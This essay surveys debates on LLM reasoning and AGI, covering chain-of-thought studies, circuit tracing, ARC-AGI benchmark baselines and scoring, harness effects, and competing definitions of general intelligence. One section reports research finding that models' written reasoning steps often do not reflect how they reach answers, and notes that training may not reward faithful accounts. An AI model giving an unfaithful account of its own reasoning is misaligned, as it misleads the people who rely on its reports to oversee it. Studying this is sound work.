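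Later successes make it hard to defend reading the study as evidence that models generally can't reason beyond a few steps. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. But a system can prove a new theorem and still be unreliable at long, dull procedures. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, thinks newer models have pushed the limit further out, though unevenly, and have not removed it.

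### From failure to absence

Keller and Eisenmann think that arguments from such failures rest on a mistaken picture of the mind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Critics find a task on which people succeed and LLMs fail, and infer that LLMs lack the ability altogether.
2. This inference is valid only if an ability is binary, so that a system has it at the human level or not at all.
3. Cognitive abilities lie on a continuum, and people have them to different extents.
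4. So the failures do not show that the ability is absent.

The conclusion is right, but the second step is too favorable to the critics. Even if an ability is binary, failing a test does not prove that it is missing, since someone who knows a rule can still make a mistake. The third step also needs evidence about the ability itself, and differences between people's test scores alone cannot provide it.

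A critic could accept the whole argument and still learn something from failure. Clever Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face, which revealed how he had been getting the answers. We learn little from a model's collapse on very long answers. But if a model manages 31 moves of the Tower of Hanoi and fails an 11-move river crossing, that suggests it relies heavily on familiar methods. Such a pattern is evidence about how the model gets its answers, whether or not reasoning comes in degrees.

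### Thinking by association

In *How LLMs Might Think*, the philosophers Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) propose a difference in kind. They leave open whether LLMs think, but argue that any thinking LLMs do is probably association without inference.

Gottlieb and colleagues begin by rejecting Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang's argument that LLMs do not think at all. Stoljar and Zhang hold that a thinking LLM would have to be rational, meaning that most of its inferences would be correct, but that it would not meet this standard. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a bad inference is still an inference. A mathematics teacher who marks a step wrong does not conclude that the pupil made no inference. Likewise, an illegal move in a puzzle does not show that a model was not thinking.

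Their own argument depends on how a thought can change. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel sick at the smell of it for years, even after learning that the real cause was poison. Information does not break the association. Two kinds of conditioning can. In extinction, the smell keeps occurring without the sickness until the link fades. In counterconditioning, the smell comes to go with something pleasant. The argument has two premises:

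1. If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a step from one thought to another, and reasons cannot, the step is probably associative.
2. Only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change the steps that LLMs make.

To support the second premise, they review the ways of changing an LLM's behaviour. Further training on text resembles extinction. A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will stop once it has been trained on enough text where other words follow "sleep". Training on human ratings resembles counterconditioning, because low ratings discourage an answer. Changing the temperature, like putting an electrode in the brain, does not target a particular thought.

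Conversation is the difficult case, since people can give a model reasons and watch it change its answer. A model can also pick up a rule from examples in its prompt. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, it can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this does not look much like associative learning, but reply that a conversation leaves the model's weights unchanged. They argue that a reason can move a thinker only if the thinker believes it, and that an LLM's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights. They conclude that nothing said in a conversation can become a belief, so it cannot change the model's mind by giving it a reason.

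This reply would also imply that a person with severe amnesia who follows an argument, accepts its conclusion and forgets it within minutes never responded to the reasons. That would be a strange thing to say, even though nothing lasting has changed in his memory. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count both passing judgements and lasting beliefs as thoughts. If a model has thoughts at all, a passing judgement could consist in the network's activity while it processes the conversation, with no change to the weights.

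It is also disputed whether association and inference differ in kind. Buckner, whose criticism of unfair comparisons with animals applies here too, regards inference as a refined form of association. His example is lions that usually leave giraffes alone but have learned to attack when one gets stuck in a sandy riverbed. On his account, the lions compare the present scene with past ones and act on the similarity, which already counts as simple inference. If he is right, the claim that LLMs think by association doesn't settle how well they reason. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that the line between association and inference may not be perfectly sharp, which makes it harder to use as the boundary between two kinds of mind.

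### Imitating someone who reasons

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, defend the opposite conclusion. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and say this can be purely behavioural. Reasoning models imitate a person thinking aloud, read what they have written and correct it. Kempt and Lavie count this process as reasoning because it solves problems, though they consider it only a limited part of what people do. They call the models' reasoning brittle because the models lack common sense and experience of the world.

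They also point out that people often reason without understanding. Many pupils learn to solve equations by copying a teacher's steps long before they see why the steps work, and adults rely on rules of thumb they cannot justify. If these people are reasoning, a lack of understanding alone does not show that a machine isn't.

Kempt and Lavie discuss an objection from Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who distinguish computation from causal reasoning. Felin and Holweg argue that people have theories about how the world works, which let them reject something as impossible even when it sounds familiar. LLMs, in their view, have only data, so they can give the same answer to two similarly worded cases when the facts differ, as they did with the car wash questions. Kempt and Lavie reply that the models' ability to correct themselves suggests they can do more than Felin and Holweg allow, and that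 most people are not reliable causal reasoners most of the time.

A harder objection is to the definition. Block's imaginary machine, which looks up its replies, can also solve problems, and Kempt and Lavie could exclude it only by saying that it does not use its own intellectual capacity. But whether LLMs use such a capacity is the point in dispute. To show that they do, one would need to show that the steps they write help produce their answers, as well as resemble a person's steps.

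### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Several experiments suggest that the steps a model writes out often do not show how it reaches its answer. In 2024 researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought, as Quanta Magazine recounts. Kempt and Lavie add that the model could not do the task without one or the other. The extra tokens therefore helped regardless of their meaning. One explanation is that each extra token gives the network more computation before it has to answer. In that case the reasoning, if there was any, took place inside the network and did not appear in the text.

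Kambhampati's group got a similar result in 2025. They replaced correct chains of thought with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. When they trained a model only on correct chains, it still sometimes reached the right solution through invalid steps, which suggests that it may have got the answer some other way.

Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, measured the effect of individual steps in openly available reasoning models. Between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal influence on the answers to benchmark mathematics questions, while the remaining 40% to 70% had more. Removing half of the steps hardly lowered the scores. Some of the steps with minimal influence may have repeated earlier results, as people often do in rough working, and deleting one copy of a repeated result changes nothing.

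These findings are evidence against treating a chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer. They are weaker evidence that no reasoning took place, since people also give inaccurate accounts of how they reached a conclusion. For the Apple study, they mean that the counts of correct and incorrect solutions in Claude's chains describe what Claude wrote, which may differ from what the network was computing, but they don't affect the study's evidence that final answers failed.

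Training may not make the chains of thought more accurate. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine he doubted that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for good results, also rewards them for describing their processing faithfully. Outsiders also have little chance to check the leading models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains. Bubeck said OpenAI had released the chain of thought behind its unit distance proof, but the release was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

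Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval". The tokens they write make them more likely to produce something useful from training next, much as a person may mumble half-remembered words to jog the memory. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching, so one of the best-known critics of machine reasoning describes what these models do as a matter of degree. His hypothesis would explain why dots can work and why models improve fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and supply endless training examples. It less easily explains a new proof, unless the model assembled it from familiar pieces, as human mathematicians often do.

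### Two steps inside the network

If the written steps are unreliable, researchers can look inside the network. Circuit tracing identifies patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable ideas, such as Texas, and maps how each pattern influences the next. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The map showed that the model went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, although it did not write "Texas". The same method showed that a model writing a poem picks out possible rhymes before it starts the line.

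This is better evidence of an intermediate step than any chain of thought, since it comes from the computation itself. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that the model has made two associations in a row, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, just as Paris calls up France. But Texas is also associated with Houston and with Dallas itself, so the model has to combine Texas with the request for a capital to reach Austin. A bare link between two ideas would not do that.

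Getting from Dallas to Austin is still a very small piece of reasoning. It needs only two facts in a fixed order, whereas Nwadike and colleagues would want to see a search. Even the 11-move river crossing is a much longer chain. Circuit tracing also takes a lot of labelling by hand and works only on some prompts.

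## How the ARC-AGI tests set and reset the human baseline

A model that solves the Tower of Hanoi may only be repeating a method that appeared many times in its training data. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet tried to avoid this problem by creating a set of puzzles that nobody could prepare for, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. It is now called ARC-AGI-1 because the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, has released two successors. Each version came with human results for comparison, but "human level" meant something different each time.

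### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone doesn't show intelligence, because developers can produce it by giving a system enough practice, as they did by having AlphaZero play millions of games of chess.

Chollet's measure covers a range of tasks. It takes account of how far each task differs from what the system has met before (its generalization difficulty), what the system knew at the start (its priors) and what it met while learning (its experience). Leaving out several weights, his formula averages this ratio over the tasks:

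$$\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

If two systems start with the same knowledge and learn a game equally well, but one needs ten rounds and the other ten thousand, the first is more intelligent. This makes intelligence a matter of degree, even though a system can have none. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that LLM-based systems began to show "non-zero fluid intelligence" only with reasoning models, but systems above zero can still differ in how much they have.

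*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that this efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one manifestation. The foundation goes further and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested label for AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition sets a threshold on Chollet's scale, and its position depends on which humans serve as the baseline.

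### A puzzle with three possible rules

Each task in the first two versions has a few pairs of coloured grids and a test grid. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the test grid. In this invented task, which is smaller than most real ones, letters stand for colours and dots for empty cells.

```
Example 1                  Example 2                  Test
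before       after         before       after         before
B B . . R    B B . . .     B . . G G    . . . G G     . G . R R
B . . . .    B . . . .     B . . G G    . . . G G     . . . R .
. . . G G    . . . . .     . . R . .    . . . . .     B B . R .
```

In the first example only the blue shape remains. The rule could be to keep the blue shape, the shape in the top left corner, or the largest shape. In the second example a blue shape in the top left corner disappears and a larger green one remains, so only the size rule fits both. The largest shape in the test grid is red, so the answer is the red shape alone. A solver that had only noticed which colours remain would get this wrong, because red disappeared in both examples.

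Solving the task requires some idea of what an object is and the ability to compare sizes, but no language or factual knowledge. Real grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and each task has its own rule. The solver gets two attempts at each test grid and passes only if every cell is right in one of them, so only the percentage passed over many tasks is a matter of degree.

### The first two versions

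The winner of a 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1 solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition score reached 53.5%, after teams began training their models further during the test. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored nearly 76% with limited computation and passed 85% with much more, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*.

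Data Phoenix calls 85% the human baseline, but other figures could also serve. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the foundation's figure of 98% to one of two people who tried the private tasks. The other scored 97%, and together they solved every task. In an independent study, 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on a set of public tasks. The task sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but o3's cheaper run probably beat the average online worker and fell well short of the two testers.

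The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the same format, but its tasks combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning the solver must infer from the examples. People took about 30 seconds on average to solve a task in the first version and 300 seconds in the second. eWeek reported that Claude 3.7 scored 0.0% at the launch, and o3 had a score of 3.0% in May, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

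Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 95.0% for the model of the same name in the company's own September table. Small competition teams also caught up. In December 2026, four of them passed 85%, and the winner scored 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the winners' press release, describes their system as using open-source AI without internet access.

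### Above one human level and below another

On ARC-AGI-2, the foundation lists a human panel at 100% and the average test-taker at 60%. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, above the average but below the panel.

Nobody scored that 100%. The foundation tested more than 400 people in person, with nine or ten attempting each task on average, and kept a task only if at least two people solved it, or part of it, within two attempts. The score is perfect because this rule removed every task that would have lowered it. The LessWrong writer knows of no person who has solved all 120 of the semi-private tasks, which the foundation uses to score models.

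Some very hard tasks probably met the two-solver requirement by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task, a group of nine will include two or more solvers about 26% of the time. Over 300 candidate tasks had fewer than two solvers, so the foundation had probably written quite a few tasks this hard.

The average is uncertain too. The LessWrong post estimates that people solved 53% or less of the semi-private tasks, while the foundation's technical paper gives 75% for a mix that includes many easier ones. The testers also had a financial incentive to skip hard tasks, because they had 90 minutes and earned five dollars for each task they solved. Some tasks may also have more than one reasonable answer, so even an ideal solver might sometimes miss the intended one.

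If "human-level" refers to an ordinary person, the average is the right comparison, and Deep Think was about 25 to 32 points above it. The panel's 100% instead shows that people can solve the tasks, so a faulty puzzle is unlikely to be the reason a model fails.

### Models that had practised

High scores on the first two versions may also overstate the models' ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The models receive the colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's chain of thought correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or include a key to the colours. This strongly suggests that ARC tasks were in its training data.

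The model is unlikely to have memorized the answers to the private tasks, because they were never published. But a developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them and check the solutions, then train on millions of the results. The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. By Chollet's formula, a model that needed all this practice is less intelligent than one that got the same score without it, but the score doesn't measure that difference.

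### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to find them out by trying things. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

In the first two versions, every solver got the same examples, so the tests could not measure how much experience each one needed. In a game, players gather their own experience one action at a time, and counting actions gives a rough measure of it. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the system finishes it in $a$, it scores

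$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. A system that finishes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions, it would score 10%.

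Some readers thought this formula made machines look worse than they were. *momom2's Shortform* called it "close to a binary metric", which a system passes only by matching the best human. That is an exaggeration, because a system that takes twice as many actions as the human still earns a quarter of the credit. Slowness alone also can't explain the scores below 1% at the launch. The foundation stops a run at five times as many actions as the human took, so every finished level earns at least 4%, and a model that finished them all would score at least that much.

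The complaint about the baseline had more substance. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best of ten players. In April the foundation replaced this with the median among players who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as one reason, because in at least one game an early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest actions. The change made the bar easier to meet, though no model was near it at the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% in the launch figures and 0.50% in the revised paper.

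The median still leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that "Humans score 100%", again meaning that at least two people finished each game. In the foundation's records for the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and the private games are harder. Using the same kind of records, OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%. A model with that score would be about as good as the average tester, but the official scale would put it less than halfway to human level.

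### What the software around a model adds

A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. The foundation's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only what the model wrote in its replies. It also deleted the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them.

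The foundation now reports results on both the standard harness and a second one, the Provider Adapter, which lets a model use its own provider's tools for managing memory. The table gives both sets of scores, and its December results come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
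| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, still a very large gain in about two months. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than on the standard harness at maximum effort.

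The foundation had good reason to be wary of harnesses. In early tests, one written with knowledge of some public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. That result reflects the work of the people who wrote the strategy. The adapter, by contrast, contains no advice about the games. It lets the model remember its earlier thinking between moves, as the human players could, though they had no scratch pad. The adapter is therefore fairer for comparing models with people, while the standard harness remains better for comparing models with each other.

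### Fewer moves than the median player

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, on the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize describes a "binary-like pattern" in which a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as people do once it has worked out how a game operates. It had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more actions than a person.

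The foundation's remark bears on whether reasoning is a matter of degree. A score of 62.7% could come from a model that plays every level a little worse than people do, or from one that understands some games well and others hardly at all. The remark suggests something closer to the second. But a level is either finished or not, which could hide gradual improvement, as all-or-nothing marking does with long sums.

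Counting actions leaves out money, too. Astra's best run on the standard harness cost 26,098 dollars for 55 games, or about 475 dollars a game. The foundation paid its human testers about 13 dollars for each game they attempted, plus five dollars for each one they finished. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency more than a thousandfold. The action count also ignores everything the player learned before the game began, which Chollet's formula would include. The model had learned from an enormous amount of text, and the person from years of living among objects and, in many cases, playing video games. Astra matched people at learning within a game, which is narrower than matching them in overall efficiency.

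### Have the goalposts moved?

Critics can point out that each time models came close to human scores, the foundation had a harder test ready. The foundation itself says the gap it wants to measure is "definitionally a moving target". TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that the foundation plans yearly releases up to a fifth version. If there is always another version, it seems that success on any one of them can't settle anything.

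In *Summits and Goalposts*, gus1365199 replies with a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions, and degenerating if they only explain away awkward results. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, for example, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be and found Neptune there. On this view the ARC series is progressive, because each version specifies particular abilities and defines success in advance.

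The dates mostly support this defence. Chollet published his definition in 2019, before any machine did well on the puzzles, and the foundation still uses it. The date of ARC-AGI-2 fits less well, since it came out only three months after o3's success on the first version. But the foundation released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, when models were still doing badly on ARC-AGI-2, so it did not invent the games because models had beaten the previous test. Its later changes to the scoring and the harness made good scores easier to get. The foundation also published its failed prediction about action efficiency, which defenders of a degenerating programme would have tried to explain away.

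The reason for dropping the grid puzzles would apply to people too, since a pupil's score also means less after practice on thousands of near-identical problems. The foundation's choice of tasks is harder to defend in this way. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A test built to that rule will show a gap at launch however much models can do elsewhere, just as a quiz on a contestant's weak subjects will make that contestant look ignorant. A low score at launch shows that people can do something models can't, but not how far models are behind people in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that the tests measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

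The human results weaken any claim that these tests mark a threshold for general intelligence. Most human attempts at the public games in ARC-AGI-3 failed, but nobody concludes that the players lack general intelligence. ARC Prize presented its human data with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The data could support that claim only as part of a wider argument, since a model that failed as often as the average tester would match ordinary human performance.

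After Astra's results, ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and repeated its statement from the launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof. It does consider the result meaningful progress. This agrees with Chollet's view in the spring, reported in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, that he expected any rapid improvement to represent real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize withholds the label because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. That is a fair limit on what the result shows, and it would apply equally to a person known only for being good at these games.

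Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will test invention, with tasks that call for new ideas rather than known ones. Ordinary people could attempt the grids and the games without training, but few people ever invent anything. If the foundation tests members of the public again and most of them fail, ARC-AGI-4 will not measure the level of an ordinary human, though it may still measure an important talent.

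## The dispute over whether AI has reached human-level intelligence

ARC Prize would not call GPT-6 Astra an artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had seen the same scores and ended the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Two people can agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they set different thresholds for the term.

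### Where the definitions put the cut-off

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains, such a system must be capable at many kinds of work and able to do them without a person directing every step. "Most" suggests a cut-off at half, but that could mean half of all jobs, working hours or wages, which are different thresholds. The value of each kind of work also changes, because when machines do a task cheaply, its price tends to fall and it makes up a smaller share of spending. The most valuable work could therefore always be whatever machines can't yet do, and the bar would keep rising even if the definition stayed the same.

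In "Levels of AGI" (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind use several cut-offs instead of one. A system is "emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, "competent" if it does at least as well as the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it beats everyone. They rate breadth separately, so a chess program can be both superhuman and narrow.

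"A Definition of AGI" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares machines with a well-educated adult across ten domains, including mathematics, vision and memory. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI, uses a stricter standard, under which a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

Suppose a system does every kind of desk work exactly as well as the median professional. Morris's group would call it competent. It would probably satisfy Hendrycks's group too, since a well-educated adult is not a professional at everything. Under the charter it is a borderline case, because it outperforms only half the people in each job. It falls far short of the Forecasting Research Institute's standard.

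Definitions also differ on whether a system must already be able to do a task or only be able to learn it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) classifies definitions by this choice and by the range of tasks they cover. That range can be all tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks in either group. A new graduate can do few jobs but could learn many. A machine like that might count as AGI under Chollet's definition, which is about learning, but not under the charter's, which is about performance.

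### Adding up uneven abilities

Anyone who tests several abilities has to combine the results, and the method can create a threshold that none of the abilities has. Suppose a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten, which gives 90. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root:

$$G = (x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_{10})^{1/10}$$

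One zero makes the product zero, so $G = 0$. The table shows how $G$ changes as the weakest ability improves and the other nine stay at 100.

| Weakest ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Raising the score on one ability from 0 to 1 lifts the geometric mean from 0 to 63. Someone who saw only the mean might think general intelligence had suddenly appeared.

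Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten domains equally and add up the scores, which puts GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. But they gave both models zero for storing new long-term memories, so the geometric mean of either model's domain scores would be zero.

Multiplying the scores for each ability makes sense if every ability is indispensable. An assistant who forgets each day's work overnight can't hold most jobs, however capable he is otherwise. But multiplying could also give a blind person a zero for general intelligence because of the vision tests, or someone with severe amnesia a zero because of the memory tests, and few people would accept those results. Adding the scores is too lenient, because it lets extra knowledge make up for a missing ability that a job may require.

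Some people instead count how many tasks a system passes. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) recounts that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. This rule allows for a couple of gaps, as we do with people, but a system that improves steadily on all ten can suddenly meet the threshold by going from seven passes to eight. The Forecasting Research Institute's "every occupation" rule is the strictest, since one failure is enough to withhold the label.

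### The claim that general intelligence is already here

In February 2026 the journal Nature published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They claim that current LLMs are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Reduced to its steps, the argument is:

1. Individual people have general intelligence, although none of them is perfect or can do everything.
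2. We credit other people with it because of how they talk, behave and solve problems, without looking inside their heads.
3. Current LLMs do at least as well on this kind of evidence, over a wide range of subjects.
4. So LLMs have general intelligence too, unless some difference between them and people is relevant.

For the third step, the four researchers sort the evidence into tiers that Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest tier is adequate conversation, at the level of the Turing test, which GPT-4.5 passed in 2025. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say LLMs have reached the first two tiers and that few humans reach the third.

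They also say that people demand more of machines than of each other. Critics fault LLMs for making things up, but people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Industry leaders ask for perfect reliability, instant learning or great discoveries. All of these demands would exclude most humans, so the complaint about a double standard is fair.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, quotes the researchers as saying that there is "no 'bright line' test" for general intelligence and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They can still consistently give a yes-or-no verdict, as they do, because a property without an exact threshold can have clear cases. Their clear cases are a human, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which does not. An LLM resembles the human in its range, but its gaps are sometimes strange in the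 way a calculator's are, so the researchers need to show that it is not a borderline case.

The second step also assumes that an achievement indicates the same abilities in a machine as in a person. As with chess, a machine may lack some of those abilities, so it is reasonable to test it more widely than a person before drawing the same conclusion. The need for wider testing does not justify setting machines a higher pass mark.

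Several philosophers replied in the comments on Daily Nous. Daniel Story noted that the researchers start from a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later dismiss the demand for a body as bias towards humans. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Story replied that the alien might be intelligent without meeting the definition of AGI, because the definition refers to human tasks and some of those involve controlling a body. The researchers could answer that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions, but whether a system counts as AGI would then depend on how many exceptions they allow.

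Will Conner objected to their treatment of agency. They accept that LLMs do not set their own goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner thinks general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly, and that the oracle analogy doesn't rule this out. His objection stands, but it would also make general intelligence partly a matter of temperament, since a person who waits for instructions may be just as clever as one who doesn't.

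Critics say a child learns from far fewer examples than an LLM. The researchers reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a year. The two do play equally well, but by Chollet's measure of intelligence, whichever player needed less practice would be more intelligent, other things being equal. The two sides can therefore agree on how much text a model needed and still disagree about what that implies.

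### Whether the bar moved down

Most people who complain about moving goalposts think sceptics keep raising the bar. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, argues that others have lowered it by weakening the term AGI. The three say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, but in recent years has come to mean high scores on benchmarks or the ability to do a large share of paid work.

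They are right that a benchmark score measures less than the competence it is supposed to indicate. They cite a comparison in which LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway. Measuring only agreement would have missed this difference. That is a good reason to test how a system handles doubt, though the same test could be given to overconfident people.

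Their account of the history is less convincing. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson wrote in 2005 that systems with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people get paid for. Goldfeder and colleagues, who quote him, note that he did not use the term AGI. OpenAI's charter set a similar economic standard in 2018, when no language model could do much paid work. Supporters of this standard therefore stated it long before any machine came near meeting it.

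Marcus and his co-authors take the original meaning partly from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under this definition, intelligence is a matter of degree with no cut-off, so nobody can say that a machine has failed to reach AGI until someone chooses one.

They also cite economic evidence, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But firms take time to reorganize around any new tool, so a small effect on the economy is weak evidence of what the tool can do. Some of their evidence about which tasks AI can perform dates from 2023, and models have changed a great deal since.

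In the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser also says the term's meaning has shifted, but in more than one direction. By some older definitions, he writes, AGI arrived several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argued in 2023 that it had, says many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence. He treats breadth and level as separate dimensions. Calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general, since a user could ask them to do almost anything, but barely articulate. So expecting AGI to outdo experts raises the bar on level, while accepting a set of benchmark scores may lower it on breadth.

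### Judging a machine whose design people know

Chen and colleagues want to judge people and machines by the same behaviour. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects that this treats the two as equally mysterious. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, so there is no alternative to intelligence as an explanation for intelligent behaviour in humans. People do know how LLMs work, because engineers built them to predict the next token. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do, without adding intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

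No machine could pass that test, however capable, because everything a machine does follows from its mechanism. People would fail it too if neuroscientists one day explained the brain. Those who dismissed Deep Blue because they knew how it worked faced the same difficulty.

Knowing that a network learned to predict tokens also doesn't explain how it predicts them. Leon Bergen says of LLMs, "we do not understand why we were successful". Researchers had to search for the circuit that leads from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and that circuit is one small piece of such an explanation.

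The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more careful version of the objection on Daily Nous. He agrees that people infer intelligence from behaviour, but says they should use everything they know, including where the behaviour came from. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocer's grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if the shopper knew that many people had been making convincing imitation fruit. Likewise, a good answer from an unaided human is strong evidence of intelligence because we know roughly how humans produce answers. The same answer from a system trained on human writing is weaker evidence, because the system may be imitating what people wrote.

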